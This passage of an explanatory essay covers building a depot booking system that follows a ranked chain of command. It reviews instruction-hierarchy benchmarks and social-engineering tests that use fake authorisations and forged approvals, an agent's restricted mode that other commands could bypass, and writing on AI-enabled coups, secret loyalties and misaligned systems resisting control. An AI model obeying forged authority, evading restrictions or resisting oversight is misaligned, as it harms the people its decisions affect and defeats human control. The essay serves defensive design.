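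The 42.7% figure makes the problem look worse than it would be in a depot with three people. A programming task has six winning style instructions on average, and a model with an independent 87% chance of getting each one right would pass only about 43% of such tasks ($0.87^6\approx0.43$). A dispute about one lorry is more like a single instruction, but a system that obeyed the wrong person in 13% of disputes would still be useless for enforcing a chain of command.

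To find out whether more levels make the task harder, the researchers built three versions of the programming tasks with the same number of winning instructions. The easiest had six levels and no conflicts, and the hardest had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. From the easiest to the hardest, accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points for a small Qwen model and by 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other models in between. Conflicts increased along with levels, so it isn't clear which caused the drop. Either way, the company has good reason to keep the list short, for example by ranking only the three employees who give the system orders instead of all 40.

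The way the levels were written also affected the results, though it shouldn't have. Replacing ranks with scores lowered accuracy on the programming tasks by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it by 5.9 for one Qwen model. When the researchers changed the scores by up to three without changing their order, at least 8% of results switched between pass and fail for five of the six models. Some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, the company should test the exact labels it will use, and test again if anyone changes them, for example from "Level 1" to "Priority: high".

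Some models did much better with time to reason. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4's score rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at its high reasoning setting, where it seemed to level off.

### Rankings of people

The tags in ManyIH-Bench belong to pieces of text, whereas Yang and colleagues tested rankings of people in Muses-Bench, a benchmark they ran on 26 models. They invented employees with job titles, temperaments and authority levels from 1 to 10, and gave each model all the employees' requests at once. The model had to list which requests it accepted and which it refused, then carry out the ones it accepted.

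Its selection score compares the accepted requests $A$ with the requests it should have accepted, $V$:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap V|}{|A|+|V|}$$

The score is more lenient than it looks. Suppose three requests are valid and the model accepts all three, plus an order from D that B has overruled. It scores $2\times3/(4+3)$, or 86%, despite agreeing to do something the commander had forbidden. Execution accuracy measures whether the answer then meets simple demands in the valid requests, such as a word limit.

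| Model | Selection score | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 |

Nearly every model was less accurate when users' requests clashed than when they were compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, so its failure rate more than doubled. GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2% to 91.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86% to 62%.

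This ability has developed unevenly across OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 selected requests very well, GPT-5.2 selected them badly, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered. Formatting errors may explain part of the drop, because a malformed answer scored zero. Whatever the cause, a company that had installed GPT-5.2 as a routine update would have had a worse system. The recovery suggests that the ManyIH-Bench scores, which predate GPT-5.6 Sol, may understate what newer models can do.

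In another part of Muses-Bench, simulated employees try to get restricted information by inventing an authorisation or playing a role. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so persistence helped the employees. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness to people who were entitled to answers. A booking system could likewise appear obedient to B because it does very little for anyone.

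Yang and colleagues say that "a fixed authority hierarchy is a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". In real use, they want authority to come from an explicit policy that others can audit, based on factors such as ownership, delegation and consent, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They worry that encoding seniority alone would entrench existing inequalities of power. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a model can follow a ranking, but not about whether the ranking is a good one. That evidence is also a little artificial, since outside raters checked the realism of a sample of the privacy and meeting tasks but not of the conflicting orders.

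### Position, role and silence

The models in Muses-Bench received everyone's requests in the usual single user message. A company that builds its booking system the same way has to choose whose order to list first, and the choice matters.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured how much the delivery of an instruction affects whether an AI model follows it. Their benchmark, WhoWins (October 2026), keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only its delivery. In one trial, instructions from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool and a saved note each require a different way of writing the same field names, so no reply can satisfy two of them. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and used code to score almost 1.9 million replies.

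When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When each had its own message, that figure fell to between 23% and 63%. So if the software pastes C's and D's orders together, the person listed first has an advantage, and if the orders arrive separately, the models often follow the later one. The company could use this bias in B's favor by always listing B first. That would be a reasonable extra precaution, but the chain of command would then partly depend on a bias that might disappear with the next update.

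The system message doesn't guarantee obedience either. In every Qwen model, an operator's instruction at the start of that message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions. It did better in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, winning 63% and 76% of the time when the model followed either instruction. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, which is close to what a booking system does, every model followed the operator's policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same labelled text opened a user message. The system or developer message also holds the tool descriptions, so the policy may be competing with them for the model's attention.

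Laddha and colleagues also numbered the instructions from 1 to 6 and told the models that lower numbers take priority. With extra reasoning, one large Qwen model followed this rule in 95% of the replies in which it chose a side, up from 76%. Another Qwen model followed it in 98.5% of the replies in which it chose a side, but in only 87.1% of all usable replies, because it sometimes chose neither. If choosing neither counts as a failure, no model reliably kept even two levels in order 95% of the time.

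The models also rarely mentioned that they had dropped someone's instruction. At most 2.9% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict flagged the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for fixed keywords, which may miss unusual phrasing, but the true figure would have to be many times higher before anyone could rely on the models to report a dropped instruction. D might therefore get a reply about something else and assume that the lorry had gone.

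Commercial models may behave differently, since WhoWins tested only open-weight models and mostly used one-line instructions that AI agents wrote and the researchers reviewed. But the sensitivity to wording has some outside support. Laddha and colleagues cite earlier work in which phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system role did.

### AI agents as bosses and subordinates

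A phrase like that might work because it sounds urgent, or because models respond to status itself. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) studied status directly by having AI agents play 14 pairs of superiors and subordinates, such as a school principal and a teacher or a police captain and a lieutenant. One agent then asked the other for something a model should refuse, with the superior asking in some conversations and the subordinate in others.

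In all six models, the responding agent gave in more often when the superior asked. GPT-5 gave in to superiors 7.4% of the time and to subordinates 5.2% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 9.8% and 6.1%. The gaps ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, making compliance roughly 30% to 60% more frequent. Superiors were also better at persuading the other agent on ordinary topics, by 1.6 to 6.4 points. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* quotes Vijjini's explanation that the models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation".

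The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The paper's separate comparison of model sizes gives smaller gaps, of 1.8 and 1.1 points, for two of the same models. A GPT-5 judge decided what counted as compliance, and human annotators agreed with it only about four times in five. Many of the requests were also mild, such as asking for a dirty joke.

Prompting helped GPT-5 a lot. When Vijjini and colleagues described the effect and told the model to avoid it, its compliance fell to 0.3% of superiors' requests and 0.2% of subordinates' requests. The small Llama and Qwen models improved much less, and still complied with 6.8% and 8.2% of superiors' requests.

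The company wants the model to defer to B when B holds a lorry, but B's position may also make the model a little more willing to do things that nobody is allowed to order. It seems prudent to give the model a plain list of levels rather than a story in which it is B's loyal junior, although nobody in this study compared the two. The limits on B's post also need a check that B's status can't influence.

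### From an order to a lorry

The company should leave as little of the ranking as possible to the model, because ordinary software can compare 1 with 2 without being influenced by who sounds important. The system should first take the sender's name from a login that the company controls, then look that person up in the current list of principals and check when any appointment ends. It should not accept a name typed in a message as proof of identity or approval. If D writes that B has approved a departure, the system should treat the order as D's until B confirms it from B's own account.

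Shared equipment makes it harder for the system to tell who is giving an order. Chen and colleagues mention assistants that treat a third party's speech as the primary user's own input, and a voice-controlled terminal on a loading dock could easily make the same mistake. Similarly, if B is still logged in to a computer, the system treats anyone who uses it as B. Short sessions help, and the system can ask for B's code again when an order is expensive or irreversible.

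Next, the software attaches the privilege level. Zhang and colleagues assume that the surrounding software assigns levels according to the developer's rules, and that end users never write them. They also warn that an attacker could tag a malicious instruction with a high level. The booking system should therefore remove anything that looks like a tag from the text of an order before adding the real tag. Only the person who appoints commanders should be able to edit the list the system uses to assign levels.

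Then the system has to resolve the conflict. The model is useful for turning ordinary sentences into a fixed form, such as "hold, lorry 12, until 4 p.m." Once the orders are in that form, a few lines of code can choose between them. If $O$ is the set of orders in force for one booking, $p(o)$ is the person who gave order $o$, and $\ell_c$ gives each person's level for actions of type $c$, the order that stands is

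$$o^*=\arg\min_{o\in O}\ \ell_c\big(p(o)\big)$$

A later order from the same person replaces that person's earlier one.

The difficult part is noticing that two orders conflict. "Give the stock count priority today" and "get the Harris order out by three" clash only if the Harris order is on a lorry that the count needs. Code won't detect that, so the model has to check for it. When it finds a possible clash, it should pass both orders to the software, which applies the ranking, or ask the two people what they meant. The model then no longer decides whose order takes priority, though it can still miss a clash.

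The dispatch software should check again before it releases anything, in case the model has misread an order or someone has talked it into the release. The check has to cover the release itself and every other way of getting the same result. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, found that the planning mode of OpenCode, a coding agent, restricted direct file editing but left other commands available, so the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode. At the depot, a rule against releasing a held lorry would achieve little if D could have the system cancel the booking and create a new one for the same load. Yang and colleagues tested both written policies and an outside filter on requests, found uneven effects, and warn against assuming that either is enough.

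The person whose order was overruled should be told at once, while there is still time to act, because they may know something the other person doesn't, such as that the load is insulin. Models rarely report an overruling unprompted, so the software should send the notice automatically, saying whose order stands, what will happen to the lorry and how to object. B's reasons may be confidential. If B is holding a load because the customer hasn't paid, D may only need to know that B ordered the hold.

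Finally, the system records the exact words of both orders, who gave them, how each person logged in, the levels and the version of the list that applied, the model version, the action and the time of the notice. The surrounding software should write this record, because a model's explanation of why it obeyed B is text the model generates and may be wrong.

### An acceptance test for a short chain

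*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test suite for its own Model Spec. The depot still has to test its own chain of command. It should connect a copy of the complete booking system to simulated lorries, and check what happened to each lorry as well as what the AI system wrote.

With B, C and D there are three pairs of people who can disagree. In each pair either person may want the hold, either may write first, and the two orders may arrive in one message or two. That makes $3\times2\times2\times2=24$ basic conflicts, and WhoWins gives good reason to include all of them. If the live system always delivers orders separately, the one-message cases can go. The company should then add the situations most likely to break the ranking:

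| Staged case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| B says hold, while C and D both say send | The lorry stays |
| C asks politely for a hold, and D demands departure in capitals | The lorry stays |
| D writes that B has approved the departure, but B has ordered a hold | The lorry stays |
| D adds a false level 1 label to an order that contradicts C's | C's order stands |
| B's appointment ended yesterday, and B contradicts C | C's order stands |
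| B orders a hold and later orders departure | The lorry leaves |
| C and D give orders about different lorries | The system carries out both |
| B orders the sale of a lorry | The system refuses |

Testers should count four kinds of error and report each separately: obeying the wrong person, obeying nobody, partly obeying both people, and failing to tell someone that their order was overruled. Otherwise, a system that does nothing whenever people disagree could appear very loyal.

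Suppose the system makes no errors in $n$ independent trials. The highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the system makes no errors in 300 trials, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. Even a system that errs once in 200 disputes, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. The company can allow for an occasional error by running more trials. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 trials with no errors, 473 with at most one or 628 with at most two. It has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it repeats the 300-trial test until the system passes, a system with a 1% error rate has about a 22% chance of passing within five attempts.

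The 1% upper bound assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty different disputes repeated ten times each provide less evidence than 300 independent trials, because a system that handles a dispute correctly once will probably do so again. If results within each dispute have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as $300/(1+9\times0.5)\approx55$ independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 5%. It is better to write 300 different disputes, with varied customers, loads and phrasing, and run each once. The depot's own past arguments are a good source. The mix of disputes also matters, because the 1% bound applies only to disputes like those in the test.

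An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one type of conflict. If the company spreads 300 trials evenly over the 24 basic conflicts, each gets 12 or 13, and 12 trials without an error are still compatible with an error rate of 22% in that conflict. Dangerous cases, such as false claims of B's approval, deserve 300 trials of their own.

How low the error rate needs to be depends on how much harm an error does. If the depot has two disputes a day on 250 working days a year, a 1% error rate means five wrong results a year. At 4,000 dollars each, they would cost 20,000 dollars, which the company might accept if the system saves much more than that, but it wouldn't accept five lorries of mislabeled chemicals. Showing that errors happen in fewer than one in 10,000 disputes would take about 30,000 trials without an error, so for such loads the company should use the all-of rule and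 require a second person's approval in the dispatch software instead of relying on the test.

A pass applies only to the version tested. The company should repeat the test after any change to the model, the wording of the levels or the tools. If only the names on the list change, a shorter check should confirm that the new commander's orders take priority and the old commander's no longer do. If the supplier updates the model automatically, the contract should let the depot keep the old version until the new one has passed.

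## Holding the commander to account and preventing abuse

A booking system that passes its acceptance test will usually do what B orders, even if B is careless or corrupt. So the company also needs a way to judge B's conduct, limit the damage B can do and, if necessary, remove B. Military law is a good place to start, because courts have spent decades working out when commanders are responsible for other people's actions.

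### Command responsibility in law

A commander can be guilty of a war crime for ordering it or for letting subordinates commit it, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*. Lawyers call the second kind of guilt command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets three main conditions for military commanders. The forces must have been under the commander's effective control. The commander must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to commit them. And the commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them for investigation.

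Courts look at a person's actual power, whatever their title. A militia leader without a formal appointment can be liable if he was able to prevent or punish the crimes. The law requires only steps within the commander's power, and a court can't simply presume that the commander knew of the crimes, but a superior who fails to keep informed can also be liable. According to a judgment in the Case Matrix Network's collection of case law, a commander who saw a crime coming and did nothing can't make up for it by punishing the culprits later.

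The standard for civilian superiors is more lenient. They must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

The company could borrow either war-crimes standard to discipline a depot manager. Suppose the booking system releases mislabeled chemicals three times in a month, and each time the dispatch software sends B a warning that B never opens. Under the military standard, B should have known, but under the civilian one B might escape blame by showing that the warnings were buried among hundreds of others. The military standard seems better for a command post, provided the company keeps the warnings few enough to read.

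### Can a machine be a subordinate?

*A Weapon is No Subordinate* by Spadaro argues that command responsibility doesn't carry over to autonomous weapons. The doctrine depends on a relationship between people, and controlling a weapon is different from controlling a subordinate. It also requires that a subordinate whom a court could punish has committed a complete crime, including the guilty state of mind, which a program can't have. Spadaro still considers the doctrine a useful framework.

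Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, instead liken such weapons to soldiers because both operate within an organised system of command. The analogy helps with Spadaro's first objection, but it is hard to see how it could show that a program has a guilty mind.

The knowledge condition is also a problem, because a commander may authorise a system without knowing what it will attack days later. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that knowing what a system can do is not enough to show that a commander should have known what it would do, because judges have already found that kind of evidence inadequate. A system that acts at machine speed may also give no warning before the harm occurs.

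None of this protects a commander who deliberately orders a machine to attack civilians, since that order is unlawful. The difficulty arises only with harm that nobody ordered or clearly foresaw. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes applying the doctrine before deployment, as the standard for whether humans have meaningful control over a weapon. A military would then have to ask whether the commander could find out about a fault, stop it and investigate it. This seems the most practical use of the doctrine, and a company can ask the same about its booking system.

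### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is to blame for some of the harm machines do. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* recounts, people normally trace a machine's error to its designer, owner or operator, who controlled how it worked. But a machine that learns from experience can act in ways that none of them controlled. Matthias concluded that society must either accept harm for which nobody is responsible or give up such machines.

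Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. In his example, which *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The bombing isn't a targeting error, and no human chose it. Sparrow thinks that nobody could fairly be blamed for it, and that armies therefore shouldn't use such weapons.

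*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and so remained in control. That is true, but it supports blaming a reckless commander much more than a careful one. A commander who activates a weapon after a year of careful tests makes the same choice as one who activates an untested prototype, but they don't deserve the same blame. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that fair blame requires some ability to predict the outcome as well as control it.

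Other replies spread the responsibility. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that the ordinary moral understanding of war is already enough to assign blame. Santoro, in his Modern War Institute essay, would extend the military's existing distinctions between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to the people who design, buy and deploy a system. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then bear more blame than one who followed procedures in good faith. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, goes further and would assign responsibilities according to what is effective and fair rather than search for the person directly guilty.

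Lawyers have made similar proposals. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes Paola Gaeta's proposal to treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary, so that a person who had enough control and foresaw the likely result is guilty of the crime. Luciano Floridi would make the people who design, deploy or supervise a system collectively liable if they were aware of foreseeable harm. Rebecca Crootof's proposed "war torts" would make the state liable for the harm, whether or not any individual was at fault.

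Holding a commander liable for everything a machine does would close the gap in theory, but John Danaher objects in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that this could punish people more than they deserve. Such liability is also hard to impose on organisations whose work is spread across many groups.

Much of the dispute becomes easier to settle if an organisation separates compensation from blame. The logistics company can pay for every load that its system wrongly releases, without finding a culprit. It can then discipline B only for problems that B knew about, or should have known about, and could have stopped. There will still be some harm for which nobody deserves punishment, as there is with some accidents that involve no AI. Sparrow would call this intolerable in war, and compensation alone doesn't answer his objection.

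### What a commander needs before blame is fair

In September 2026, witnesses discussed these problems before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. Military Times quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendations.

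Time is the easiest of these to check. If $n$ people each spend $H$ hours a week reviewing $N$ recommendations, the average time for each one is

$$t=\frac{nH}{N}$$

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, with humans still validating the targets. The article doesn't say how many analysts Ukraine has or how long they take, but ten analysts working 40 hours a week would have two minutes for each of 12,000 targets. If a proper check took ten minutes, the job would need 50. The article warns that exhausted people may end up approving recommendations they can't really evaluate.

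The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly doubted a computer's warning of an American missile attack. Petrov had one alert to consider and knew that the system was new. Someone who must approve 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

Sometimes nobody checks an AI system's individual decisions, and it is more honest to admit that. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a human approving each shot, because waiting during a mass attack could get people killed. Blaming an operator for one bad shot would then make little sense. The commander should instead answer for when and where the system is switched on, which rules it follows and how closely someone monitors it.

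The commander also needs information that doesn't come from the system. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators said American forces were probably responsible. The school stood next to a naval installation and had once been inside its compound, but it had been a school for years and had its own website. A commander could miss that kind of fact on a targeting screen but find it in an independent source. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings or said whether AI helped select the target, so the strike isn't evidence of an AI failure.

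Power to stop the system has to exist in practice. If B has a "hold" button but gets a reprimand for every late lorry, B will soon learn not to press it. Training matters too. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that statistical AI systems can give very different outputs after small changes in their inputs. Someone used to ordinary software wouldn't expect that. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends training for operators, commanders and technical staff.

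Before B takes the post, the company should write down how many decisions B will review, what B will see, how B can stop the system and what training B has had. If B's 400th decision of the day is to approve a bad booking, the company can't fairly claim that B considered it carefully.

### The moral crumple zone

Without such a record, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the people behind it.

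One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe where the accident began, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

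The rules can also make the human the only possible culprit. In 2009 an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard, after its autopilot handed control back to the pilots. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. No standard covered how well the handover worked, so under the rules only the pilots could be found to have failed.

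In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was looking down and may have been watching a video. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, while prosecutors never charged Uber. She was partly to blame, but her job was to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over in an instant, which people are known to do badly.

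Elish also describes a case where this didn't happen. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her examples illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is. Still, it seems wise for a company to read the logs before it says who or what was at fault.

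### Who answers for a bad appointment

B has to answer for B's own orders under every ranking rule, but the people who made B the commander have to answer for different things under each one.

If the company chose B by rank, the managers who promoted B will reasonably say that they were filling another job. Responsibility then belongs to whoever decided that this grade was enough to command the booking system. That decision may be years old and unsigned, so it can be very hard to find who made it, even when the commander is easy to identify. A senior commander also has more power to shift blame onto a clerk.

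A faulty test leaves better evidence. Suppose B scored 92%, but every question came from weeks when the booking system worked normally. Anyone can read the questions and see that nobody tested B on failures. The person who approved the test should answer for that omission, and so should any manager who heard about it and kept using the results. But everyone may use the score to avoid responsibility. People can also blame an experienced commander more harshly, because they assume that an expert should have noticed the problem.

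If a company chooses its commander by lot, whoever signed the list of candidates is accountable for the appointment. The winner may never have wanted the job. If the company orders a reluctant clerk to take command for a month without training, it has practically created a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Candidates should be able to leave the pool before the draw, and the winner should get the same training as a commander chosen any other way.

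The company can apply the logic of command responsibility to all these people. It should ask what they knew or should have known about the candidate, and whether they acted when problems appeared. A board that ignores three complaints about B is at fault even if its original choice was excellent.

### A commander whom the system always obeys

Commanders can be held to account after the fact only if they can't escape it. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) considers what happens if they can. In a human army, an order passes through many people, who can question, delay or refuse it. As obedient machines replace those people, a corrupt order meets less resistance. At the extreme, one hacker, one disloyal leader or one misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its designers didn't intend) could take control of the whole force.

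The officers who pass on a commander's orders can be an important check on abuse. If ten officers must each pass on an unlawful order, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the order gets through about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). If obedient machines replace nine of them, it gets through 90% of the time. Real officers watch one another, so their refusals wouldn't be independent, but replacing them with obedient machines would still make the order more likely to get through.

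Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others believe to be neutral. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to superior AI abilities, such as planning or hacking.

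Both works consider systems far more capable and more widely deployed than those militaries now use, so their arguments about risk don't include a measured probability. But Torges points out that the danger rises well before full automation, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. Competition between states also pushes them to automate.

He takes three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on orders verified as genuine, for example by cryptographic authentication. Containment limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach. Soundness of command checks the order itself, by requiring a second party's agreement or by letting those who receive it refuse on narrow grounds.

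Dividing control of the machines among several commanders makes small losses more likely but a total loss much less likely. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance a year of taking over any given commander's account. If one account controls every machine, the chance of losing them all is 1%. If five accounts each control a fifth, the chance of losing at least one fifth rises to 4.9%, but the chance of losing three fifths or more falls to about one in 100,000. This protection works only if the accounts fail independently, and one flaw in shared login software could expose all five.

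Commanders have good reason to support the first two safeguards, because both protect their control from outsiders. Soundness of command restricts the commanders themselves, and Torges expects them to resist it, though they are usually the ones who have to approve it. A company has a similar problem if B is also the manager who decides whether B's orders need a second signature.

### What the ranking rules do about abuse

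None of the three selection methods tests for honesty. Choosing by rank gives other people years to notice misconduct, but it also gives control of the booking system to someone who already controls budgets and careers, and a leader who wants a loyal commander can promote one. An expert may have less formal power but know which logs nobody reads. Choosing by lot makes it hard to plan abuse in advance, since a plotter can't be sure of getting the post.

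Frequent draws create another risk, however, because they put more people in command. Suppose 2% of the people in a large pool would misuse the post. With one appointment for the year, there is a 2% chance of getting such a person. With a new draw every month, the chance of getting at least one is

$$1-0.98^{12}\approx 21.5\%$$

Rotating commanders is a sensible precaution against slow corruption but a bad one against a sudden, irreversible act. A manager who takes small bribes needs time to do much damage. Under rotation she loses the post after a month, and her successor may find the evidence, but someone who wants to use an army's machines to seize power may need only an afternoon in command.

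Joint approval works better against sudden acts. If a second person must approve and is drawn independently from the same pool, the chance that both would misuse the post is 0.04% in any month and about 0.5% over the year. The benefit disappears if the commander chooses the second person or writes that person's appraisal. The best use for a lot may be to draw the second signatory separately for each dangerous order, so that nobody has time to collude. The company could still choose its commander by rank or by test.

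### Should the system refuse unlawful orders?

Soldiers must normally obey, but "I was following orders" isn't always a defence. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a subordinate can use it only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

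The case for giving AI systems a similar rule is that they are replacing the people who now refuse. A machine has no career or family to fear for, so a commander can't threaten it into firing on a crowd. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. If a system obeys every order from its commander, only other humans can provide protection, and automation reduces their number.

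Opponents fear that a machine would be judging its commander. It could misread the law or the facts and refuse a lawful order during a battle. An enemy could exploit the rule by feeding the system false information that makes a military target look like a hospital. The people who write the refusal rules would also gain influence over operations, which is part of what worried the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. And a misaligned system could use legality as an excuse to resist human control.

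Much depends on how often the system would be wrong. If a share $u$ of orders is unlawful, and the system refuses a share $d$ of the unlawful orders and $f$ of the lawful ones, the share of its refusals that are correct is

$$\frac{u\,d}{u\,d+(1-u)\,f}$$

Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful. If a system catches 95% of unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones, fewer than one in 100 of its refusals would be correct, and commanders would soon demand a way to switch it off. A narrower rule might catch only half of the unlawful orders but wrongly refuse just one lawful order in 100,000. About 83% of its refusals would then be correct.

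This favors a test of manifest illegality, which limits refusal to orders that any reasonable person would recognise as criminal. The system would refuse to shoot prisoners, but it wouldn't assess whether an attack's expected civilian harm was proportionate. The test misses a lot. An order to destroy a building that maps show as part of a naval base looks lawful even if the building is now a school. Catching that mistake requires better information and a human with time to use it.

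If an order is doubtful but not manifestly illegal, the system can pause and refer it to a lawyer or a second officer. This is reasonable when a delay is harmless, but not when a missile is seconds away. When the system refuses an order, it should give its reason and report the order to someone outside the chain of command, without locking the commander out or acting against them. If the order was lawful after all, humans can still carry it out themselves.

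The company can write an even shorter list of things its booking system must refuse to do, such as falsifying safety papers or deleting the record of an order. It should test those refusals the same way it tests the ranking, and B shouldn't be able to remove anything from the list without someone else's agreement.

### Removing a commander

A human has to decide whether B is unfit, because the system shouldn't. Department of the Army policy has long let a senior commander relieve a subordinate commander they have lost confidence in, for reasons such as misconduct, poor judgement or inability to do the job. Final relief normally needs written approval from a general in the chain of command, but the senior commander can suspend the subordinate from duty while an investigation continues.

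The company could copy this split between suspension and removal. Suspension has to be quick, so any one of several named people, such as the safety manager or a director, should be able to order it within minutes. Removal is slower, and whoever appointed B should decide on it after B has seen the evidence and replied. To discourage rivals from abusing suspension, the company should bar anyone who suspends B from taking over the post. It should also lift the suspension after perhaps two days unless the appointer extends it.

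Sometimes a subordinate is the only person in a position to act. The U.S. Navy's regulations allow a junior officer to relieve a captain in extraordinary circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The officer must be next in line for command and unable to consult a common superior. The officer must also be certain that the captain isn't following instructions unknown to the officer, and convinced that any prudent and experienced officer would consider relief necessary. The condition about unknown instructions would suit the depot too. C may think that B is holding a lorry for no reason when head office has told B in confidence that the customer is under investigation.

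Good grounds for removing a commander include giving a forbidden order, hiding an error, trying to edit the list of principals, ignoring repeated warnings and approving bookings without reading them. The company can check whether the commander reads bookings by planting a few that are obviously wrong. Illness or a lapsed qualification may also end an appointment, without implying misconduct. A bad result alone shouldn't be enough for removal, because a careful commander will sometimes be wrong.

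Like any other handover, a suspension should take effect at a recorded time. B's standing orders also need a quick review, because one of them may be the reason for the suspension. For example, a ban on shipping faulty brakes should stay in force, but an instruction to route every load through B's brother's firm should be cancelled.

The removal file should record the grounds, the evidence, B's reply, who requested the decision, who approved it, and when each step happened. Neither B nor the person who removed B should be able to alter it. Someone also has to maintain it. The Pentagon created an action plan on civilian harm in 2022, but according to Military Times, its inspector general reported in May 2026 that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a data platform had ended, and a senior committee had stopped meeting. The depot should give one named person outside the chain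 of command the job of keeping its records, and the time to do it.
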